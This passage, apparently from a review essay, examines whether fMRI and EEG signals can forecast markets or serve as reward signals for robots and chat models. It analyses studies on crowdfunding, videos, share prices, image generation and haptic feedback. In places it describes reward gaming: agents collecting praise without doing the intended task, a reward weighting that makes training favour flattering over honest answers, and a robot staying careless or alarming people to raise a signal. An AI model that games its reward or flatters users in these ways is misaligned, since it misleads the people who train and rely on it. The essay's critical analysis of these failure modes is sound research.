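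They repeated the experiment with 32 people and 36 projects. Again, only accumbens activity forecast funding. The brain model classified 61.1 per cent of outcomes correctly, compared with 55.8 per cent for a model using ratings and choices. But 22 of the 36 projects failed, so predicting failure every time would also have scored 61.1 per cent. Unless the researchers balanced the test data, the link between accumbens activity and funding is better evidence than the accuracy figure.

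### Videos and share prices

Tong, Acikalin and colleagues (2020), in *Brain activity forecasts video engagement in an internet attention market*, analysed brain scans of 36 people who watched 32 science and nature videos from YouTube. Viewers had to watch the first 4 to 8 seconds of each video and could then skip the rest. The researchers tried to forecast how many views a day each video had received on YouTube and how much of it people typically watched. For each forecast, the table shows the variation explained, adjusted for the number of measures, and the cross-validation error, which is calculated on videos left out of the fitting.

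| Data used | Views: variation explained | Views: error on new videos | Share watched: variation explained | Share watched: error on new videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in the laboratory | 0% | 0.870 | 35% | 0.097 |
| Ratings of feelings | 0.5% | 0.854 | 0% | 0.122 |
| Brain activity | 28% | 0.790 | 16% | 0.120 |
| All three | 23% | 0.875 | 51% | 0.097 |

Brain activity gave the best forecast of views, although its error on new videos was only 9 per cent lower than that of a forecast from people's choices. For the share watched, how long the volunteers had watched was the best single predictor. Adding the other data raised the explained variation from 35 to 51 per cent but did not reduce the error on new videos, so the better fit may not generalise.

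The brain activity that helped forecast popularity came mainly in the first four seconds, when the accumbens was more active and the insula less active for popular videos. This fits the theory that early feelings matter most. The YouTube figures were older than the scans, so some participants may already have seen them. Tong and colleagues found the same pattern after excluding the few people who recognised any of the videos, but they acknowledge that people can be familiar with a video without realising it.

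Share prices are harder to forecast, because traders compete to use any information that would predict them. Stallen, Borg and Knutson (2021), in *Brain Activity Foreshadows Stock Price Dynamics*, showed 34 people price charts for 14 unnamed American companies, updated each chart ten times, and asked after every update whether they would invest a dollar. A second experiment, with methods registered in advance, used 39 other people and 14 other shares. The volunteers' choices did not forecast the next day's price in either experiment.

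Accumbens activity forecast rising prices in the first experiment but not in the second. In both experiments, the insula was more active just before a price reversed direction. Stallen and colleagues then trained a classifier on each experiment and tested it on the other. Classifiers that used insula activity, the previous price movement and the interaction between them were right 58 per cent of the time on the second experiment's shares and 66 per cent on the first's.

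The higher score is less impressive because prices in the first experiment tended to reverse anyway. Judging by the regression, always betting on a reversal would have been right about 62 per cent of the time. For the second experiment, the researchers chose shares with no significant tendency to reverse, so the 58 per cent is a better test of the brain signal, but it fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.073). All the prices were also historical, so neither experiment tested the forecasts in live trading.

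### Films and broadcasts recorded with EEG

EEG would be much easier than fMRI to use with a robot, but *Central EEG Beta/Alpha Ratio Predicts the Population-Wide Efficiency of Advertisements* (2022) notes that fewer forecasting studies have used it. *The prediction of market-level food choices by the neural valuation signal*, a 2023 study of a restaurant chain, attributes this partly to fMRI's ability to detect activity beneath the cortex, where the accumbens lies. EEG forecasts therefore have to rely on other signals.

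In *Your Brain on the Movies*, Christoforou, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2017) combined EEG with eye movements recorded during trailers to predict how films would do at the box office. *Individual EEG measures of attention, memory, and motivation predict population level TV* (2019) linked EEG to television audiences and Twitter activity. The 2022 advertising study used the ratio between two brain rhythms.

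Another approach measures how similar a viewer's EEG is across two viewings of the same clip. *Spatiotemporal consistency of neural responses to repeatedly presented video stimuli* (2023) reports that the film moments with the most similar responses are often suspenseful, tense or surprising. This similarity may predict how an audience will respond because it reflects attention. An agent rewarded for it could learn to alarm people, since alarm holds attention just as pleasure does.

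### A direct test of the theory

In 2025, Genevsky, Tong and Knutson tested whether brain activity generalises better than choices. They reused scans of 32 people from the crowdfunding experiment and 33 from the video experiment, and asked 2,956 people online to choose among the same projects and 992 to choose among the same videos. For crowdfunding, the brain data explained 25 per cent of the online choices, while the scanned people's own choices explained 10 per cent. For videos, the figures were 22 per cent and less than 1 per cent.

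They then divided the online volunteers into quarters by how closely their age, sex, education and other characteristics matched those of the scanned group. The table shows the share of the variation in crowdfunding choices that was explained.

| Online group | Choices of the scanned people | Brain activity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar quarter | 19% | 21% | 36% |
| Least similar quarter | 8% | 23% | 27% |

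As the theory predicts, forecasts based on choices became less accurate as the groups grew less alike, but forecasts based on brain activity did not. Different people's accumbens responses to the same project or video were also significantly similar, while their medial prefrontal cortex responses were not. When the researchers drew smaller samples from their data, 20 to 25 people were enough for a statistically significant forecast.

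The percentages somewhat overstate how well the model predicts, because it was tested on the items used to fit it. With two brain measures and 36 projects, noise alone would explain about 6 per cent of the variance on average. The online choices also correlated weakly with the original markets, at 0.12 for crowdfunding and 0.24 for videos. Genevsky, Tong and Knutson attribute this to differences in people, timing and procedure. An item's popularity depends heavily on who is choosing and how, so there may be no single "public value" for the accumbens to reflect.

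Other recent work suggests that accumbens activity does not measure every kind of value within one person either. In *Hippocampal blood oxygenation predicts choices about everyday consumer experiences*, Basavaraj, Reimann and colleagues (2025) found that activity in the hippocampus, a region best known for its role in memory, predicted choices about experiences. The region around the accumbens and the insula had been more useful for predicting choices about money.

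### Few items and many places to look

A study that scans 30 people to forecast the results of 36 projects has only 36 outcomes to predict, and scanning more people does not increase that number. The table compares the number of outcomes in the main studies and shows which studies tested their forecasts on new items.

| Study | Items | Region that forecast the outcome | Better than the same people's ratings or choices? | New items? |
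|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berns and Moore | 87 songs | Accumbens | Yes, by an uncertain margin | No |
| Falk and colleagues | 3 campaigns | Medial prefrontal cortex | Yes | Yes, with a region chosen beforehand |
| Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson | 36 projects, twice | Accumbens | Yes | Yes |
| Tong and colleagues | 32 videos | Accumbens and insula | For views, but not for the share watched | Yes, by cross-validation |
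| Stallen and colleagues | 14 shares, twice | Insula, with the previous price | Yes | Yes |
| Genevsky, Tong and Knutson | 36 projects and 32 videos, reused | Accumbens | Yes | No |

Small numbers of items also make published results look stronger than they are. With 36 items, a correlation must be at least 0.33 to be significant at the usual level. If the true correlation is 0.2, only about one study in five will find a significant result, and the correlation it reports will be at least 65 per cent too high. If journals publish mainly those studies, most published correlations will be overestimates. Replication is the best check on this problem. The accumbens result for crowdfunding held in a second group, but the registered experiment on share prices confirmed only one of the two original findings.

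Testing more brain regions and time windows also raises the risk of a false positive. Three regions and three time windows give nine tests, and if these were independent, the chance that at least one would appear significant by luck would be 37 per cent at the usual 5 per cent threshold. Researchers reduce this risk by choosing regions from earlier work. All the fMRI studies in the table did so except the one by Berns and Moore, who selected regions whose activity followed the teenagers' liking for the songs, not the songs' sales. Tong and colleagues also specified the opening seconds of the video as the period of interest and treated the other periods as exploratory.

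Different brain regions forecast different markets. Tong, in *When Neural and Behavioral Forecasting Works*, argues that forecasts depend on how well the laboratory task matches the market. Genevsky, Tong and Knutson mention a related idea, that the insula should matter more in markets where people avoid losses, such as insurance, and the medial prefrontal cortex where they think about time or other people. This could explain why the medial prefrontal cortex worked for anti-smoking campaigns. Researchers can properly test the idea only if they name the region before they see the results, since otherwise almost any outcome would fit.

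Activity in a brain region is also uncertain evidence of a feeling. Suppose the accumbens responds in 80 per cent of the moments when people anticipate a gain and in 40 per cent of other moments. If people anticipate a gain a quarter of the time, only 40 per cent of the responses occur when they are anticipating one. A forecaster can ignore what the signal means as long as it predicts sales, but someone who wants to use it as a reward can't, because the agent will go on to produce things that nobody has tested. The crowdfunding and video experiments give some reason to doubt the inference from activity to feeling. In both, accumbens activity forecast the market, but people's reports of pleasant excitement, the feeling that researchers associate with the accumbens, did not.

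### From a market forecast to a reward

The experiments support the claim that some brain responses contain information about value that ratings miss, at least when researchers average them over a group. This information is useful to a company deciding which of 36 films to make, but much less useful for training a robot to suit one person. If the theory is right, accumbens activity forecasts markets well because it leaves out Vᵢ, the part of value specific to the individual, which is what a personal robot most needs to learn.

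In the crowdfunding experiment, brain activity predicted a person's own choices with 57.8 per cent accuracy, while ratings predicted them with 86.4 per cent. If each method was equally accurate for acceptances and refusals, by the 1/J² rule an agent would need roughly 22 times as many brain labels as ratings to learn the same thing.

Popularity is also a doubtful goal. People watch videos that they later regret watching, and the share of a video they watch doesn't measure that regret. The quitline is an exception, because many of the smokers who called it were doing something they had already decided was good for them. An agent trained to produce a strong accumbens response in the first four seconds of a video would have an incentive to make the opening striking but not to make the rest worth watching. The correlations also come from items that people made for other purposes, so they may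 not hold when an agent searches for whatever raises the signal most.

Finally, fMRI is far too slow to reward each step. The scanner takes an image every two seconds, the blood responds 4 to 6 seconds late, and the volunteer has to lie still. Each crowdfunding project took 16 seconds on average, so having 25 people score 36 items would take four hours of scanning in total. At that rate, having them score the 150,000 steps on which Kim, Shin and Lee trained their simulated arm would take almost two years of continuous scanning.

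A designer could instead scan people as they watched a few dozen recordings of finished robot behaviour, and use the scans to choose among the behaviours. A designer could also train a model to predict the brain response from the scene, as Zhuang and colleagues did for their simulated car. But the forecasting studies have each collected responses to only a few dozen items, too few to train a model to predict how the accumbens will respond to new behaviour.

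## Comparisons with people's stated preferences and judgments

Sales and donations measure what a crowd does, but the standard for a robot that works for one person is what that person thinks of its behaviour, ideally after time to consider it and with the relevant facts. Comparing a brain signal with this standard is difficult because a decoder fitted to rare errors may be detecting surprise instead of disapproval.

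### When surprise and preference disagree

Suppose a household robot receives a reward of −1 whenever software detects that its owner is surprised, and +1 otherwise. The table compares this reward with one based on whether the owner likes what the robot did.

| | Liked | Disliked |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected** | The robot puts the coffee on the usual mat. Surprise detector: +1. Preference: +1. | It scrapes the door frame, as it has every day this week. Surprise detector: +1. Preference: −1. |
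| **Unexpected** | It wipes up a spill that nobody had mentioned. Surprise detector: −1. Preference: +1. | It drops the cup. Surprise detector: −1. Preference: −1. |

The two rewards match for the coffee and the dropped cup but differ for the door frame and the spill. Calibration sessions usually contain only cases where they match, so a decoder that detected only surprise could get a perfect score.

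The surprise detector would do worse in use. If 70 of the robot's 100 acts are expected and liked, and ten each are expected and disliked, surprising and liked, and surprising and disliked, the detector gives the right reward for 80 but misses half of the acts the owner dislikes. Because its mistakes are consistent, the robot would learn that scraping the door frame is fine and that wiping up spills is not.

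### Evidence that separates them

One way to separate surprise from preference is to give observers a reason to want another person to fail. In 2010, Marco-Pallarés and colleagues recorded EEG from people who watched someone else gamble. Some observers had nothing at stake, some won and lost along with the gambler, and some won when the gambler lost. The gambler's losses produced the feedback-related negativity (FRN) in the first two groups, and the gambler's wins produced it in the third.

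All the observers saw the same kind of game, so this reversal is good evidence that the averaged wave depends partly on what the observer wants, and so reflects the observer's own interests. A worker who fears that a robot will take their job might react to its successes as if they were errors. But people with nothing at stake also responded to the gambler's losses, which suggests that self-interest is not the only influence on the wave.

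Another test is to make errors as common as correct actions. Chavarriaga and colleagues report that this shrinks the error-related potential (ErrP) but does not remove it, so the rarity of errors only partly explains the signal. Poole and Lee add that frequent errors alter the average response, which probably makes single responses harder to classify.

The 2010 experiment by Iturrate, Montesano and Minguez did not test their suggestion that brain signals could capture individual preferences. As Poole and Lee describe it, a simulated arm had to select the middle of five objects, so the right answer was the same for everyone.

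Luo and colleagues came closer to measuring preferences by having people watch two short clips of an agent's behaviour and silently choose one. The software then selected one of the clips at random. If it selected the other clip, the viewer's brain was likely to produce an ErrP. From many such choices, the software learned a reward that gave the preferred clips higher totals. The random selection was wrong about half the time, so the rarity of errors could not explain the response. The ErrP was a response to the software's selection and not to the agent, so a viewer could also have chosen a clip in which the agent did something unexpected.

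Viewers have to choose deliberately with this method, so it loses some of the effortlessness that makes brain signals attractive. It is also inefficient. At the average decoding accuracy of 67 per cent that Poole and Lee report, each choice read from the brain carries 0.085 bits, so it takes about 12 to provide as much information as one reliable button press. Luo and colleagues reported that they could collect brain feedback faster than explicit answers, but it would have to be about 12 times as fast to make up the difference.

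### A reward that changes as the agent improves

If a signal combines disapproval with surprise, the penalty for a mistake depends on how often the agent makes mistakes. In a simple model, the response is the sum of a disapproval term, which is 1 if the observer dislikes the move and 0 otherwise, and a surprise term, which is the probability that the move would have turned out the other way.

| Share of wrong moves | Response to a wrong move | Response to a right move | Difference |
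|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 1.80 | 0.20 | 1.60 |
| 5% | 1.95 | 0.05 | 1.90 |

Suppose the software subtracts this response from the robot's task reward, and taking enough care to avoid a mistake reduces that reward by 1.2 points. If half the robot's moves are wrong, it loses only 1.0 point more for a wrong move than for a right one, so it gets more reward by being careless. At an error rate of 20 per cent, the difference is 1.6 points and the robot gets more reward by being careful, even though the observer dislikes the mistake equally in both cases.

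A robot that starts out making many mistakes could therefore keep making them, because the observer comes to expect mistakes and reacts to them less, which weakens the signal the robot learns from. If it makes few mistakes at first, each one provokes a strong reaction and its error rate stays low. A yes-or-no label would reduce the problem, because in this model a threshold of 1 separates right from wrong moves in every row. But the responses are much closer to the threshold when the error rate is 80 per cent, so noise would cause more labelling errors.

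Stated feedback also changes. MacGlashan and colleagues, whose work Poole and Lee review, had people give feedback on behaviour of varying quality and found that the feedback depended on what the agent had done before. People praise a good action less once it becomes routine. They may also praise a mediocre action while the agent is struggling and criticise the same action later.

MacGlashan and colleagues dealt with this by changing what their algorithm, COACH, takes the feedback to mean. It treats the feedback as the advantage of an action, which is the action's value minus the value of the agent's usual behaviour:

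A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

If a route is worth 0.5 and the robot's usual routes are worth 0.2, the feedback is +0.3. Once the usual routes are worth 0.8, the feedback for the same route is −0.3. An algorithm that stored both numbers as fixed rewards would give the route a value of zero. COACH correctly makes the robot more likely to take the route in the first case and less likely in the second.

An observer's prediction error could be used in the same way, because it also compares an outcome with an expectation. The observer's expectations would have to keep up with the robot's actual performance, and the decoder would have to detect pleasant surprises as well as mistakes. Wirth and colleagues looked for a positive signal in the P300, a brain wave that grows with surprise. According to Poole and Lee, Wirth's group could distinguish a simulated robot's moves towards a target from its arrival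 there. But a robot makes several moves for each arrival, so the rarity of arrivals could account for some of this difference.

### Satisfaction with generated images

*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used the viewers' own judgments as labels. Ten healthy people, with an average age of 21.5, each judged 130 computer-generated images. In each trial, they read the text prompt for five seconds, saw it with the image for three seconds, and then pressed a button for "Satisfied" or "Unsatisfied". Some prompts asked for things that image generators often get wrong, such as an exact number of objects. The best decoder, LaBraM, the large model pretrained on other people's EEG, predicted the answers with 80.7 per cent accuracy on balanced data. A simpler classifier, a support vector machine, reached 77.9 per cent.

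This accuracy applies only to clear cases. Participants rated each image a second time immediately afterwards, and Zhang and colleagues excluded the trials in which the two ratings differed. They argue that an ambivalent viewer does not produce a distinct error signal. Even if they are right, an image generator in ordinary use will also encounter ambivalent viewers. Excluding these trials and balancing the two classes left 100 of the 130 images. If the other 30 had all been ambiguous and the decoder had guessed on them, its overall accuracy would have been about 74 per cent. The true figure is probably higher, because some of the 30 were removed only to balance the classes.

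The exclusions also affect what the decoder can be said to measure. Someone who changes their answer after a second look may have noticed that the image has six ice cubes instead of seven. The analysis removed such corrections, even though they are part of considered judgment.

### A window set by the button

Zhang and colleagues had the decoder use the EEG from 2.3 to 0.3 seconds before the button press, to avoid the brain activity that accompanies the hand movement. When they tested different windows, accuracy was highest between two seconds and one second before the press, and the electrodes over the motor cortex contributed little. Both results suggest that the decoder was not just detecting hand movement.

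It was probably not detecting a standard error response either. If participants could answer only after the image had been visible for three seconds, the window started at least 0.7 seconds after the image appeared. An error response to the first sight of the image would have ended by then, although a viewer who noticed a fault later could have produced one within the window. The support vector machine was also nearly as accurate as the best decoder, even though it used only frequencies between 8 and 45 hertz, which excludes most of the slow waves that make up the error response.

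The decoders may instead have detected a longer process of evaluation, differences in attention, or activity from facial muscles and eye movements. Removing the frontal electrodes lowered LaBraM's accuracy the most, from 80.7 to 75.9 per cent. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the prefrontal cortex's role in judgment. But a frown also produces strong signals at the front of the head, and they describe no step that removes muscle or eye activity from the recordings.

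Setting the window by the button press can also reveal how long the person took to answer. If someone presses half a second after the rating period begins, the window contains 1.8 seconds of the image and 0.2 seconds of the rating period. If they take 1.5 seconds, it contains 0.8 seconds of the image and 1.2 seconds of the rating period. If people were slower to reject images than to accept them, a decoder could distinguish the answers by detecting which part of the trial the window covered. Starting the window at a fixed time after the image appears would avoid this. It would also suit the people Zhang and colleagues intend the system for, who may be unable to press a button.

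### Did the brain signal improve the images?

The system used the decoder to decide when to stop revising an image. It kept the image if the estimated probability that the viewer was satisfied was at least 0.5. Otherwise, a language model that can process images compared the image with the original request and rewrote the prompt, and the generator tried again, up to five times. The EEG gave no information about what was wrong with the image.

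Five people judged the results. The table gives the share of images they found satisfactory and their average rating out of 5 for four of the seven generators tested.

| Image generator | Satisfactory, first image | Satisfactory, final image | Rating, first image | Rating, final image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 3% | 28% | 2.56 | 3.08 |
| Qwen-image-plus | 39% | 80% | 3.31 | 4.01 |
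| GPT-4o Image | 65% | 92% | 3.67 | 4.16 |
| Doubao-seedream-4-0 | 58% | 95% | 4.13 | 4.23 |

The final images were clearly better than the first ones, but Zhang and colleagues made no other comparison and did not test a system that rewrote the prompt without EEG. The two measures of stated preference also gave different results for Doubao-seedream-4-0, whose share of satisfactory images rose by 37 percentage points while its average rating rose by only a tenth of a point.

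To see why the missing comparison matters, suppose that 65 per cent of first images are satisfactory and that the decoder correctly identifies 80 per cent of the satisfactory images and 80 per cent of the unsatisfactory ones.

| Effect of rewriting the prompt | Always rewrite five times | Stop when the EEG indicates satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Each new image has the same 65% chance of being satisfactory | 65% | 88% |
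| Each rewrite fixes half of the bad images and never spoils a good one | 99% | 88% |

In the first case, the brain signal produces the whole improvement, because it lets the system keep a good image when it gets one. In the second, the system would do better without the signal, which sometimes makes it stop at a bad image, and the only benefit of stopping early would be to save computing time. Measuring the first image and the EEG-guided result would give 65 and 88 per cent in both cases.

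Zhang and colleagues cite the steady rise in GPT-4o's scores over five rounds as evidence that the EEG gave the system consistent guidance. But the language model that rewrote the prompts could have produced the same rise without the EEG. Researchers could test this by shuffling the decoder's outputs between images, so that the system stopped just as often but regardless of the viewer's response to each image.

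### Tuning the sense of touch

*Neuroadaptive haptics* (Gehrke, 2025) compared brain signals and ratings in the same people. Participants in virtual reality picked up an object with a glove and put it down at a marked place. The object always changed colour when they grasped it. Some trials added a sound, a vibration in the glove, or both, so there were four feedback options.

Participants completed 140 trials, using a slider after each one to rate how consistent the experience felt with the real world. The software divided each person's trials at the median rating and trained a decoder to tell the higher-rated half from the lower-rated half. The decoder's accuracy averaged 70 per cent. An agent then tried to find the person's best option, using the slider ratings in one session and the decoder's output in another. It stopped once it had chosen the same option five times in a row.

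For the eight people who completed both sessions, the agent settled on the option with the highest average rating from the first 140 trials as follows:

| | Correct with EEG | Wrong with EEG |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct with ratings** | 1 | 2 |
| **Wrong with ratings** | 1 | 4 |

It was right for three people with ratings and for two with EEG. Picking one of the four options at random would be right for two people on average, and for three or more about a third of the time. Neither kind of feedback did measurably better than guessing, so the experiment cannot show whether brain signals are as good as ratings or worse.

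The learning algorithm may partly explain this result. It began by choosing at random and learning quickly from each reward, then reduced both the randomness and the learning speed after every trial. If the software applied the published formulas step by step, both fell almost to zero after about 21 trials, when the agent had tried each option only about five times. The agent would then have mostly repeated the option it rated highest, and the run would have ended at about trial 26. Several runs with each kind of feedback did end after 25 to 30 trials, so this similarity may come from the algorithm rather than the quality of the feedback.

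People's ratings of the colour change alone and of vibration also became more positive during the first 140 trials, so the option with the highest average may no longer have been a person's favourite when the agent began to learn. Gehrke suggests that the slider added further errors. It returned to the middle after every trial and required a large arm movement, so tired participants may have avoided extreme ratings. When a decoder disagrees with a person's stated judgments, it may be because those judgments are wrong.

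### A decoder inherits the meaning of its labels

Gehrke describes the aim as adapting touch feedback to people's preferences, but participants used the slider to rate realism. Someone might enjoy hearing a "plop" when picking up a virtual ball while knowing that real balls make no such sound. They would rate it low for realism, and the decoder would learn to associate their brain response with a low score. The agent would then avoid a sound the person liked.

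The same applies to any decoder fitted to labelled examples. The decoder estimates P(L | x), the probability of the label L given the recorded signal x. This equals the probability of approval only if the label means that the person approves. The table shows what an agent would learn to produce in several of the experiments if decoding were perfect.

| Experiment | What the label recorded | What a perfectly decoded reward would favour |
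|---|---|---|
| Salazar-Gomez and colleagues | Whether the arm chose the target marked by the lamp | Obeying the lamp |
| Santaniello and colleagues | How close the agent's actions were to near-optimal ones | Imitating the researchers' trained agents |
| Luo and colleagues | Whether the software selected the clip the viewer had chosen | Behaviour that viewers choose in short clips |
| Gehrke | Whether the sensation seemed consistent with the real world | Realistic sensations |
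| Zhang and colleagues | Whether an image satisfied the viewer after a few seconds | Images that look right at first |

A decoder also learns any consistent bias in its labels. Suppose a participant dislikes 40 of 100 images but, out of politeness to the researcher, marks 10 of those 40 as satisfactory. A decoder that reproduced the labels perfectly would miss a quarter of the images the participant disliked.

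The brain response to those 10 images might still reveal the dislike, and a decoder might label them unsatisfactory. But the researchers would count this as 10 mistakes, and when choosing between decoders they would prefer one that reproduced the polite answers. This weakens the claim that brain signals avoid the biases of stated answers, because they avoid a bias only if the calibration labels are free of it.

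Better labels are possible. The crowdfunding experiment described earlier gave people a reason to answer honestly, because one of their decisions cost them real money. Researchers could calibrate a decoder on choices like these and test it on cases where people might hide their opinion. They could also explain the consequences of a behaviour to participants and ask them to judge it again a day after their first judgment. If the decoder agreed with the later judgment more often than the original button press did, it would provide information that the button press did not.

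### Brain signals beside ratings

Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes using brain data to train foundation models, the large models behind chatbots and image generators. Developers already train these models on people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Donoso argues that a rating leaves out much of what happened in the rater's brain, such as hesitation, effort and confidence, and would add a brain signal to the reward. For a request x and an answer y, the model would maximise the average of

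r(x,y) + αB(x,y) − β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]

Here r is the score from a model of people's ratings, and B is a number derived from activity in brain regions involved in valuation. The weights α and β set the influence of the terms other than r. The last term penalises the model being trained for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, where π is the probability it now gives an answer and π₀ is the probability it gave before this training. Nobody can scan a rater for every answer the model tries, so another model would have to predict B for new answers. The proposal is theoretical and reports no experiment, but it cites the study by Zhang and colleagues as possible early evidence.

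The weight α on the brain signal determines how much an immediate reaction can outweigh a rating. Suppose a chatbot can give an honest but unwelcome answer, which raters score at 0.8 on reflection, or a flattering one, which they score at 0.6. The brain signal is 0.2 for the honest answer and 0.7 for the flattering one. With α = 0.3, the total reward is 0.86 for the honest answer and 0.81 for the flattering one. With α = 0.5, the rewards are 0.90 and 0.95, so training favours the flattering answer.

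Donoso also suggests using signs of confidence to decide how much weight to give each rating. This seems safer because the person's answer would still determine which behaviour is good, and the brain signal would affect only how much the model learned from that answer. Signs of surprise could mark unusual answers for review without counting against them. In the household example, the robot would ask about the spill instead of losing a point for wiping it up.

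Donoso expects that adding EEG to a rating session would cost little extra, while fMRI would be more expensive and less comfortable. But the calibration described earlier takes up time in which people could be giving ratings. Donoso cites a useful test, that brain data is worth collecting only if it costs less than behavioural data or provides something that behaviour can't reveal.

Brain and physiological signals could avoid some problems with stated ratings. People who rate thousands of answers get tired and careless. Some are reluctant to criticise, or give the rating that serves their own interests. Poole and Lee report that people tend to give more positive than negative feedback, and that agents have exploited this by collecting praise without doing what their trainers intended. Involuntary responses are harder to adjust out of politeness or self-interest, though people can still influence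 them by looking away, tensing their muscles or thinking about something else.

A brain response is hard to fake because it is fast, but its speed also limits what it can reflect. Suppose a robot silences a noisy refrigerator by unplugging it. The owner may feel immediate relief, and their brain response within the next second cannot reflect the fact that the food will spoil by evening. If the owner knows what the robot did, they can give it a low rating despite the quiet. They can also change the rating when they learn something new, whereas the original brain response stays the same. A designer could treat the brain signal as provisional and let a later statement replace it.

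### Consent and withdrawal

A person can't choose to stop having brain responses the way they can refuse to give a rating. Volunteers in Zander and colleagues' cursor experiment influenced the cursor without knowing it, and a household robot could similarly collect feedback from someone who had forgotten they were wearing a sensor. People need an easy way to stop the recording, and the agent must not treat the missing signal as approval, which it would do if it counted every undetected error as a success.

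In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, which calls on governments to protect mental privacy and ensure free and informed consent. Zhang and colleagues similarly ask for encryption, informed consent and safeguards against unauthorised decoding. Gehrke recommends processing EEG on the headset instead of sending it to a server, which would reduce the risk of disclosure.

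Stored brain recordings raise a further problem, because the people who provide them must agree to uses that nobody can yet describe. Donoso counts it as an advantage that future discoveries may allow researchers to extract new signals from data collected today. Someone who lets a robot learn whether they like its route may not want the same recording to reveal their mood or an illness ten years later. Limiting consent to a stated purpose and setting a date for deleting the raw recording would address this, but would also rule out the later uses that make the data attractive to developers.
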